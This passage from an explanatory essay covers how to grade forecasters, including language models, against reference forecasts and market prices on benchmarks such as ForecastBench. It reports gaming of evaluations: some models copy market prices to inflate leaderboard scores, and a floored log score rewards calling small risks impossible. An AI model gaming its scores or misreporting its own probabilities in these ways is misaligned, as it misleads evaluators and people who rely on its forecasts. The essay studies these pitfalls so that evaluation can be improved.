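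Karger and colleagues reply that little information will stay private if teams are large and share it freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The reply is weaker for more obscure information. If each person's chance is only 1%, the whole team would miss the article about 61% of the time. Someone who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

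Forecasters may also report forecasts that differ from their own beliefs because they expect the other forecasters to be biased. Karger and colleagues argue that this makes little sense when the others have strong track records. But those records come from questions with known outcomes, and the same people could still have a predictable bias on questions about the next century.

A forecaster who reports 0.7 against a reference of 0.7 scores zero whether they are shading from a belief of 0.9, believe 0.7 because they made the same mistake as the panel, or reached 0.7 from separate evidence. Removing the reward for agreement would remove the reason for shading, but it wouldn't correct an honest mistake. Agreement based on separate evidence is a reason to trust the reference more. Since all three cases get the same score, an evaluator has to look at how the forecasters reached their answers.

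### Which distance to use for rare events

The choice of scoring rule matters even when everyone is honest and the reference is correct. Suppose the reference puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5%, and two forecasters say 0.1% and 1%. If 0.5% is the true probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is how much more log loss each forecaster can expect than someone who reports 0.5%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from 0.5% | Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.5% |
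|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000016 | 0.0041 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 0.0015 |

Suppose the reference puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5%. A forecast of 0.1% does better on squared distance than a forecast of 1%, because it is 0.4 percentage points from the reference rather than 0.5. But 0.1% is a fifth of the reference, while 1% is only double it. If the disaster happens, the log score penalty is 6.9 for the lower forecast and 4.6 for the higher one. Weighting that difference of 2.3 by the 0.5% chance of a disaster gives about 0.0115. If no disaster happens, the lower forecast does better by only about 0.009, so the higher forecast has the better expected log score.

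Under squared distance, the 0.1% forecast gets the better grade when the reference is below 0.55%, and the 1% forecast does when it is above. Under the log score, that change happens at about 0.39%, so the two rules rank the forecasts differently only when the reference is between those values. This range widens as the lower forecast approaches zero. For forecasts of 0.01% and 1%, it runs from about 0.22% to 0.505%.

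*The problem with the Brier score* objects that the rule is too lenient toward very low forecasts, as in the earlier earthquake example, because people judge such errors by ratios. The objection is strongest when a decision depends on the ratio. An official who sets a precautionary budget in proportion to the risk would spend a fifth of the right amount after hearing 0.1% instead of 0.5%. Yet that error adds only 0.000016 to the average squared loss. One error of 0.10 on an ordinary question counts as much as 625 such errors, so a squared score on a mixed test barely measures skill at rare events.

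Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found that conclusions about forecasts of world events varied greatly across a wide range of proper scoring rules. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score. For questions about rare catastrophes, the log score is usually the better choice, and the evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

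The log score doesn't correct for an error in the reference, though. If the true chance of the disaster were 0.1% and the reference were 0.5%, the log score would favor the 1% forecast over the correct 0.1% forecast. Squared distance would happen to rank them correctly.

To avoid infinite penalties under the log score, evaluators often treat any probability below some floor, such as 0.1%, as equal to the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the score then stops being proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is below the floor does better by reporting zero. By the same arithmetic, reporting zero scores better than honestly reporting any probability up to about 0.27%. Training a model with this rule would reward it for calling small risks impossible.

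Some evaluators need to grade much smaller probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers the chance that a language model produces a particular harmful output, which may be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One measure it compares is the squared difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, which penalizes a tenfold error equally at any scale. But this measure can be misleading when the reference is noisy. For example, the previous section's lopsided reference averaged the true probability of 0.10, but this measure would favor a forecast of about 0.07.

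### When the reference is much more accurate than the forecasters

The best defense of proxy scoring is that these distortions are small if the reference is much more accurate than everyone it grades. Suppose the true probability is 0.90 and the reference says 0.88. The ranking of two forecasters reverses only if the midpoint of their forecasts falls between 0.88 and 0.90, which rarely happens if most forecasts are far from that range. A forecaster who copied such a reference would also produce good forecasts, though we would learn nothing about the forecaster's own judgment.

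Hege and Kutyniok (2026) provide some support for this defense in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*. They graded each language model against an extremized combination of other models' forecasts. The resulting scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and were almost as good at predicting future performance. However, simple averages and medians sometimes worked poorly as references. A strong correlation across many models can also hide mistakes in grading the best ones, which are closest to the ceiling.

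Proxy scores can also improve forecasts when used as incentives. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which people judged unlikely events more accurately under proxy scoring than when they were simply asked for their judgments. The Brier score produced a similar improvement. This suggests that shading need not be a serious problem when people expect the reference to be better than their own judgment.

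The defense weakens as forecasters approach the reference's accuracy. Suppose the reference's typical error is 0.05 and model A's errors are uncorrelated with the reference's. Model B is less accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's. The table shows how much of A's proxy score comes from the reference's error, and how inaccurate B can be before A gets the better grade.

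| A's typical error | Share of A's score due to the reference | B gets the better grade if its typical error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 6% | 0.227 |
| 0.100 | 20% | 0.128 |
| 0.050 | 50% | 0.081 |
| 0.025 | 80% | 0.060 |

B can get a better grade than A despite having a larger error, and the possible gap grows as the reference becomes less accurate relative to A. B's error can be about 13% larger than A's when A's typical error is four times the reference's, about 60% larger when A is as accurate as the reference, and more than twice as large when A's error is half the reference's.

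Language models are already close enough to skilled human forecasters for errors in the human forecasts to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports results from ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about real events, that correspond to Brier scores of about 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best language models at the time. If the superforecasters' typical error was 0.10, the gap in scores implies a typical error of about 0.16 for the models. If the two groups' errors were also unrelated, the superforecasters' errors would account for about 27% of the models' proxy scores. This measure would also rank a model that copied the superforecasters above one that was more accurate than they were.

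## Market prices as the reference for language models

Many of the questions used to test language models' forecasting come from prediction markets, and each has a market price that serves as a reference forecast. An evaluator can grade a model by how close its forecast is to that price, or wait for the outcome and compare which of the two was more accurate.

### Targets and baselines

A price used as a target replaces the outcome. If y is the forecast and r the price, the score is (y − r)², and copying the price earns a perfect grade. A price used as a baseline leaves the outcome ω in place. The evaluator computes Brier scores for both the forecast and the price and subtracts one from the other:

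(y − ω)² − (r − ω)².

A negative result means the forecaster did better than the price. The event's unpredictability cancels, so the expected result is (y − θ)² − (r − θ)², where θ is again the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.90 and the price is 0.70.

| Forecast | Score with the price as target | Expected score with the price as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the truth) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
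| 0.70 (a copy of the price) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Using the price as the target gives the correct forecast and the worst one the same grade, and gives the forecast that copies the price a better grade than either, while using the price as a baseline ranks all three correctly. But a baseline score needs an outcome, so it can't grade a forecast of human extinction. It can only show how accurate prices are, and whether model forecasts contain information that prices lack, on questions that resolve.

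Subtracting the price's score never changes the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it shifts all their scores equally. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions. The subtraction matters when forecasters answered different questions. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.08 on questions where the price scores 0.10, and another has 0.07 on easier questions where the price scores 0.06. The second forecaster has the better score, but only the first improved on the price.

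### How ForecastBench scores market questions

ForecastBench has used prices in both ways. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" (for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month), which software generates from public databases. The rest are "market questions" (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030), which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites publish a crowd forecast instead of a trading price, but the benchmark treats the two alike. The institute also gives forecasters the price from the day it drew up the questions, ten days before the deadline.

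*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally used the market price as a temporary target. Until a market question resolved, a forecast's score was its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. The outcome then replaced the crowd forecast. Karger, Chen and colleagues justified this rule on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

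Because the crowd forecast changed every night, a forecaster could gain by disagreeing with the price in the prompt. If that price was 40% and later rose to 65%, a forecast of 60% scored 0.0025, better than the 0.0625 for copying the old price. The rule rewarded forecasters for anticipating news that traders would learn later, but penalized them for correcting a mistake that traders had not yet noticed.

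Even in the first results, models' scores on market questions depended heavily on whether they saw the price. On the questions that humans also answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on market questions without the price and 0.107 with it, with otherwise similar instructions. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 either way. The market scores combine resolved and unresolved questions, so they are probably lower than scores against outcomes alone would be.

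The current rule makes the price a baseline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, and measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the formula, which for a market question amounts to

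(y − ω)² − (r − ω)² + C.

Here C is the price's average squared error across questions, which returns the result to a familiar scale. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did. Under this rule, a forecast about Mars has no score until the question resolves, whereas it would have had one within days under the original rule.

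Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √S), where S is the average adjusted score. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described the index as a proper scoring rule. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The institute conceded the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking, because taking the square root of the averages doesn't change their order.

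### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favor systems that can look up a lot of data.

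The claim was based on a test of whether the evidence ruled out equal accuracy. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, because a test on too few questions would also miss a real difference. The institute cautioned that many of the confidence intervals overlapped and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had noted earlier that the superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment.

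A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving machines with a snapshot of people, and that those people had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The first point is sound, but the second is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues report that the 39 superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts for about half of the nine-day exercise. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were really dataset questions.

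Its most serious objection was that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or reusing market prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before one decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, compared with 0 for a 100% forecast, so the superforecasters' better result is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

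*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis with open code that a pseudonymous forum author published in August, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to test whether anyone had beaten the market price. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of several hundred entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. Two of these appeared to beat it, about as many as chance alone would produce if none had a real advantage.

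Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median had better Brier scores than the market price, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Each difference would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that it is fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out weeks before. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked first on the same leaderboard.

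Dominus also describes the 442 entries as scoring worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with a newer price. ForecastBench measures difficulty with the price on the day forecasts are due, while the price in the prompt is ten days older. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would therefore on average score 0.0076 worse than the benchmark's zero point, and some of the 442 may have done little worse than that. When Dominus used the older price as the standard, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

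The published scores are also hard to compare over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to C, which rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. The rise in C also affects claims about relative accuracy. Good Judgment converted the April figures to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With August's value of C, the same difference would have made the AI system's error only about a third larger.

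The difficulty adjustment seems to work reasonably well. According to Dominus, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings in the institute's simulations, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The adjustment could still be unfair if the price is easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the price when the price was near 50%, but reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the wider pool changed their score by only 0.0006.

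More recent evidence comes from Metaculus, where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions during the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 that would replace the 2024 snapshot, but the results do not appear to be out as of early December.

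### What resemblance to a price shows

The suspicion that models copy market prices began with GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because market prices are spread across almost the whole scale. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a forecaster who adjusts each one by about 4 points in a random direction will still have a correlation of about 0.994 with them. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are also nearly settled, with a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and a competent forecaster who hadn't seen the price would often end up close to it.

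The exact matches are harder to explain. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying also distorted the leaderboard, where GPT-4.5 ranked above newer models on market questions. Models that could see prices improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on these questions, while models that could not see them improved by 0.036. An evaluator who looked only at the first group would have missed more than half of the improvement.

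For most of the leading entries, there is no way to tell why a forecast closely matches the market price. One anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions. Its developers may have included the price in the prompt or looked up a newer one, or their system may have read the same news as the traders. The superforecasters also had market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

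Withholding the price gives better evidence. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. Giving the models the price raised the index by about 16 points in the typical run.

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
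| Price shown in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, their forecasts were worse than the price itself. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) makes the same point about football. It criticizes studies that feed bookmakers' odds into a model and then praise the model for coming close to the bookmakers' accuracy, because a model that starts with the odds and ends up less accurate than they are has lost information.

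Showing models the market price can be useful. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words speakers will use, for instance on a company's earnings call, and found that models were much better calibrated when instructed to start from the price and revise it. A fair test compares such a system with the price alone, rather than with a model that didn't see the price and so started with less information.

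A forecast can also be less accurate than the market price and still add useful information to it. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.55 and a model's forecast is 0.70. The forecast's squared error is 0.0225 and the price's is 0.0025, but moving the price a third of the way toward the forecast, to about 0.57, would reduce its squared error to about 0.0003. To detect such information, Vaticinus Research predicted outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together, and measured how much the log score improved.

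Combining a frontier model's forecast with the market price improved the log score by about 0.001 per question over the price alone, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. Adding an individual superforecaster's forecast instead improved it by about 0.09. At these rates, the evidence for the combined forecast over the price grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 questions for the models and every 11 for the superforecasters. The human figure comes from one round and 23 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, found slightly higher values for outside systems that do their own research, but it considers that result fragile.

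These findings seem to conflict with the earlier evidence from *When Do Language Models Add Value?* that models can improve existing forecasts. This may be partly because those gains were larger where a market or crowd had few participants, while ForecastBench selects heavily traded questions. Models would then have more to add where the price is a poorer reference.

A model's resemblance to market prices doesn't show how well it would forecast a question that has no market. Someone who only needs a good probability for next month's election may not care whether the model copied it, but a developer who wants to use the model on extinction risk, where there is no reliable price to copy, needs to know how well it forecasts alone. The baseline models' 51.5 is a better indication of this than their 68.1, although those models had no search tools and the best systems do.

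### How prices go wrong

Market prices can be very accurate forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared five years of prices from the exchange Kalshi with public weather forecasts for seven American cities. The market beat the most accurate public forecast in six of them. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller. When the two differed, the public forecast later moved four times as far toward the market as the market moved toward the forecast. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) also found that the latest market price had better Brier and log scores than models trained on outcomes, although the test covered only 18 markets.

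Those temperature markets resolve within a day or so, and traders get constant feedback. Prices are less reliable when few people trade, because a single bet can move them and other traders may not correct the change. Prices in related markets can also contradict each other. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes seven linked markets on January rainfall in Dallas whose prices could not all be right. A language model detected the inconsistency and gave the prices less weight. An evaluator who used those prices as the target would have given the model a lower grade for doing so.

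Prices also tend to stay away from 0% and 100%. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) found that after news organizations had called Arizona and Nevada for Joe Biden in the 2020 election, market prices still implied only an 86% chance that he would win Arizona and 93% for Nevada, possibly because some traders were convinced that Donald Trump would win and bet large sums on it. Measured against the Arizona price, a forecast of 80% scores better than one of 99%, with a squared error of 0.0036 rather than 0.0169. The same distortion at the other end of the scale would price an impossible event at 7% or 14%. For a catastrophe with a true probability of 0.1%, an error of that size would outweigh any difference between forecasters.

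Market prices are less reliable as probabilities when traders must wait longer for a payout, because they could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose traders know an event can't happen in the next ten years, and safe investments pay 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 after ten years if the event doesn't happen is worth about 68 cents today, because that sum would grow to $1 by then. Traders have no reason to pay more, so the event's implied probability could stay as high as 32%. For a one-year question, the limit is about 4%. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' money. It could also pay out early based on a later forecast, but traders would then be predicting that forecast instead of the event. Neither solution helps with questions about human extinction, because traders who bet on it could not collect if it happened.

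Prices in conditional markets, which cancel all bets if a stated condition isn't met, can reflect correlation rather than causation, as could the earlier forecasts of deaths with and without a mask mandate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 market on whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A weak economy could cause a Democratic victory and then continue into 2027, so the price would reflect a link between the two even if the victory had no effect on the economy. Using this price as the target for a causal question would penalize a model that correctly answered "no effect".

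More trading would not fix this, because even an accurate price estimates a different quantity. Alexander reports a possible solution from conversations with experts, which is to ask an AI system for separate forecasts under many combinations of background conditions, then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 forecasts, which is impractical for people but not for an AI system. To test such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe its effect.

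### Training models on prices

Developers can also train models to match market prices, which are less noisy than outcomes, but the model then learns any errors in the prices too. Levy used a training method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose the question is whether a die will show a six, and it does. When the outcome is the target, an answer of 100% gets the most reinforcement, even though the correct probability was one in six. If the target is instead a market price of 17%, the answer closest to 17% gets the most reinforcement.

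With only 512 questions, a few unlucky draws can change how much this noise affects the model. Levy ran the experiment with random outcomes twice, drawing new outcomes the second time. In one run the model did about as well as one rewarded only for formatting, and in the other it came closer to a model trained on the correct answers.

Levy found that, for real events, training on current Polymarket prices worked better than training on the outcomes of resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment because the two groups of models differed in more than their training target. The models trained on prices read summaries of current information, while the others had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. Levy also chose the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, where prices are likely to be most accurate.

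Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, agree that noisy outcomes are a central difficulty, but warn that training a model only on market forecasts makes it hard for the model to surpass them. They suggest giving less weight to markets with little trading. This would keep the model from learning the worst prices, but it would still learn errors that well-traded markets share, such as prices that stay too far from 0% and 100%.

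Another option is to combine market estimates with outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict whether company takeovers will go through. When a deal is announced, the target for its probability of failure gives 30% weight to the market's estimate and 70% to the actual outcome. The market's weight shrinks to zero as the deal nears its conclusion. If the market gives a new deal a 10% chance of failing, the target is 0.73 if the deal fails and 0.03 if it succeeds. With outcomes alone, the targets would be 1 and 0, which the paper says encourages overconfident forecasts.

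If the market estimate is right on average, so is the blended target, and the variance due to the outcome falls by about half (0.7² = 0.49). If the estimate is too high by 10 percentage points, the target is too high by only 3. The paper also uses the market estimate from a week after the forecast, so to get the best possible score, the model has to anticipate what traders will learn in that week rather than repeat the current price.

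## Correcting the grade for the reference's errors

An evaluator who knows what kinds of errors a reference makes can remove much of their effect from the grades. That knowledge may come from questions that have already resolved, from known error rates, or only from how often forecasters agree with each other. Corrections that use less information about outcomes require more assumptions about the forecasters.

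### Learning from a resolved sample

Suppose two models have answered 1,000 questions, and the evaluator knows the outcomes of a random 100. Scored against the reference, model A's average score over all 1,000 questions is 0.010 lower than model B's, and lower is better. On the 100 resolved questions, A leads by 0.012 against the reference but trails by 0.004 against the outcomes, so the reference overstates A's lead by 0.016. If it does the same on the rest, A's corrected lead is 0.010 − 0.016 = −0.006, which puts B ahead.

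Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have machine predictions for many cases and real measurements for a few. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as real measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer. The correction works however bad the predictions are, because the measured cases reveal the predictions' bias. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

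In the example, the corrected lead equals the outcome lead on the resolved sample, −0.004, plus the difference between the two proxy leads, 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002, for a total of −0.006. The reference only adjusts for the resolved questions having happened to suit A slightly better than the full set. A later version of the method multiplies this adjustment by a weight that is close to 1 when the reference's predictions are good and shrinks toward 0 when they are poor.

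The correction removes bias but brings back the noise of outcomes. On a single question, it changes A's lead by

2(y_A − y_B)(ω − r),

where y_A and y_B are the two forecasts, ω is the outcome and r is the reference. If the forecasts are 0.10 apart and the event has a 30% chance, this quantity has a standard deviation of about 0.09. With 100 resolved questions, the corrected lead then has a standard error of about 0.009, which is larger than B's apparent advantage of 0.006. The evaluator would need more than 900 resolved questions before that advantage was twice its standard error.

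The savings are larger when the answers are easy to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labeled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, because a computer can usually detect the arms in a photograph. Even if a reference forecast may show that A tends to do better on elections than on wars, it can't show which way a close election will go. The noise from such unpredictable outcomes stays in the correction, so evaluators of forecasts should expect to save less.

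Each forecaster also needs its own correction. Suppose that on the resolved questions, outcome scores are worse than proxy scores by 0.170 for A and 0.154 for B. Adding the average, 0.162, to both forecasters' scores would leave A's false lead of 0.010 unchanged. Mozer shows that when a language model marks essays from two groups in an experiment, using one correction for both groups biases the comparison. Collecting more human marks doesn't reduce this bias.

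### Why questions that resolve early are not a random sample

The correction is unbiased if the evaluator chooses the cases to check by simple random sampling, as *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes. A funder who repeats ten studies chosen at random from 100 meets this condition, but an evaluator who uses whichever forecasting questions have resolved so far usually does not.

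A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" the day it happens, but it can seldom resolve as "no" before the deadline. Suppose there are 100 such questions with five years to run, and each event has a 40% chance of happening by the deadline, spread equally over the five years. After one year, about eight questions will have resolved, all as "yes". Suppose also that two forecasters are graded against a reference that says 40% on every question. One forecaster also says 40% every time, which is correct, and the other says 90%.

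| Lead of the 40% forecaster over the 90% forecaster | |
|---|---|
| Against the reference, on any question | 0.25 |
| Against outcomes, on the eight resolved questions | −0.35 |
| After the correction | −0.35 |
| Against outcomes, expected once all 100 resolve | 0.25 |

The reference was perfect, and the correction reversed a ranking that had been right. Waiting another year would not help much, because the new resolutions would also be "yes".

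Other questions have the opposite bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator could include it in a 2025 test only because the answer was "no", since a "yes" could not have been known until 2026. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. A model that knows the date of the test can work out those answers without forecasting.

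The paper's solution is to keep only questions for which the evaluator could by now have confirmed every possible answer. The evaluator therefore chooses questions by their deadline, regardless of when they resolved. This gives a fair sample of questions with short deadlines, but the evaluator may want to correct grades on questions with long ones.

Weighting can correct for some differences between the resolved questions and the full set. If economics accounts for half of the resolved questions but only a fifth of the full set, the evaluator can count each resolved economics question 0.4 times and each of the others 1.6 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works when the weights are known and similar cases behave alike in both groups. Weighting can't correct a sample in which every resolved question came out "yes", nor can it make up for the absence of a type of question that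 never resolves, such as one about human extinction.

A single event can also settle many answers at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hidden coin flip that makes every event in a period either two-thirds or one-third likely. A calibrated forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% each time and has an expected log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who bets on one side of the coin expects 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. If there is a gambler on each side and there are enough questions, one of them will almost always beat the calibrated forecaster. An evaluator who based the correction on that period would mistake the winner's luck for skill, and more questions from the same period would only make the evaluator more certain. The evaluator therefore needs resolved questions from several separate periods.

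### Correcting for known error rates

Even recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, one system that looked up answers with a search tool got 1% to 5% of them wrong, and Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions incorrectly or controversially. Suppose 5% of records are wrong and a forecaster believes an event has a 0.1% chance. The forecaster should then expect the event to be recorded as having happened about 5.1% of the time, so reporting 5.1% gives a better expected score. The paper shows that such errors make the log score reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. It doesn't offer a better rule, because that would require a model of the errors.

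An evaluator who knows the error rates already has such a model. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, consider a yes-or-no answer that is sometimes wrong. Let e₊ be the chance that the answer is "no" when the event happens, and e₋ the chance that it is "yes" when the event doesn't. If the reference is a probability, the evaluator first turns it into an answer by a random draw, so a reference of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time.

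Let S(y, 1) be the ordinary score of a forecast y if the event happens, and S(y, 0) its score if the event doesn't. When the answer is "yes", the surrogate score is

[(1 − e₋)S(y, 1) − e₊S(y, 0)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋),

and when the answer is "no", it is

[(1 − e₊)S(y, 0) − e₋S(y, 1)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

Suppose e₊ is 0.2, e₋ is 0.1 and the forecast is 0.8. The Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

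| Brier score of a forecast of 0.8 | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" | Average if the event happens | Average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Corrected | −0.131 | 0.726 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the event happens, the answer is "yes" 80% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.1 × (−0.131) + 0.9 × 0.726 = 0.64. These are the scores the forecast would have received from the true outcome. The uncorrected averages are only 0.42 apart instead of 0.60, because wrong answers multiply the difference by 1 − e₊ − e₋ = 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 restores it. A negative Brier score makes no sense for a single question, but only the averages matter here.

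The rule in effect replaces "yes" with about 1.29 and "no" with about −0.14. These numbers average 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so the rule turns a biased answer into an unbiased reference. But the earlier finding that an unbiased reference is never noisier than the outcome doesn't apply here, because it covered only references between 0 and 1. The corrected reference falls outside that range and is always at least as noisy as the outcome.

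Liu and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

P(yes)P(no)[S(y, 1) − S(y, 0)]² / (1 − e₊ − e₋)²,

where P(yes) and P(no) are the chances of each answer. The next table applies this to events with an 80% chance. It shows how many times as many questions the evaluator needs to match the precision of grading by outcomes.

| e₊ | e₋ | 1 − e₊ − e₋ | Questions needed, relative to outcomes |
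|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 156 |

If e₊ and e₋ add up to 1, no number of questions is enough. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that the answer carries no information about the outcome in this case. For example, an answer that is "yes" 30% of the time regardless of the outcome has error rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

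The correction also needs accurate error rates. Suppose the evaluator uses error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, but e₊ is really 0.3 instead of 0.2. The corrected answer then averages about 0.86 when the event happens instead of 1, so a forecaster who believes 0.80 would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.69. The evaluator can measure the error rates of automated resolutions by checking a sample by hand, but can't do this for a panel's forecasts about the next century because the outcomes aren't known yet.

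### Estimating the error rates from three peers

Liu and colleagues found that an evaluator can sometimes estimate the error rates from the forecasts alone. For each question, the evaluator picks three of the forecaster's peers at random and turns their forecasts into yes-or-no answers. The evaluator then counts how often one peer says "yes", how often two peers both do, and how often all three do.

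Let p be the share of events that happen. If the peers' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed, the three frequencies are

one peer: p(1 − e₊) + (1 − p)e₋

two peers: p(1 − e₊)² + (1 − p)e₋²

three peers: p(1 − e₊)³ + (1 − p)e₋³.

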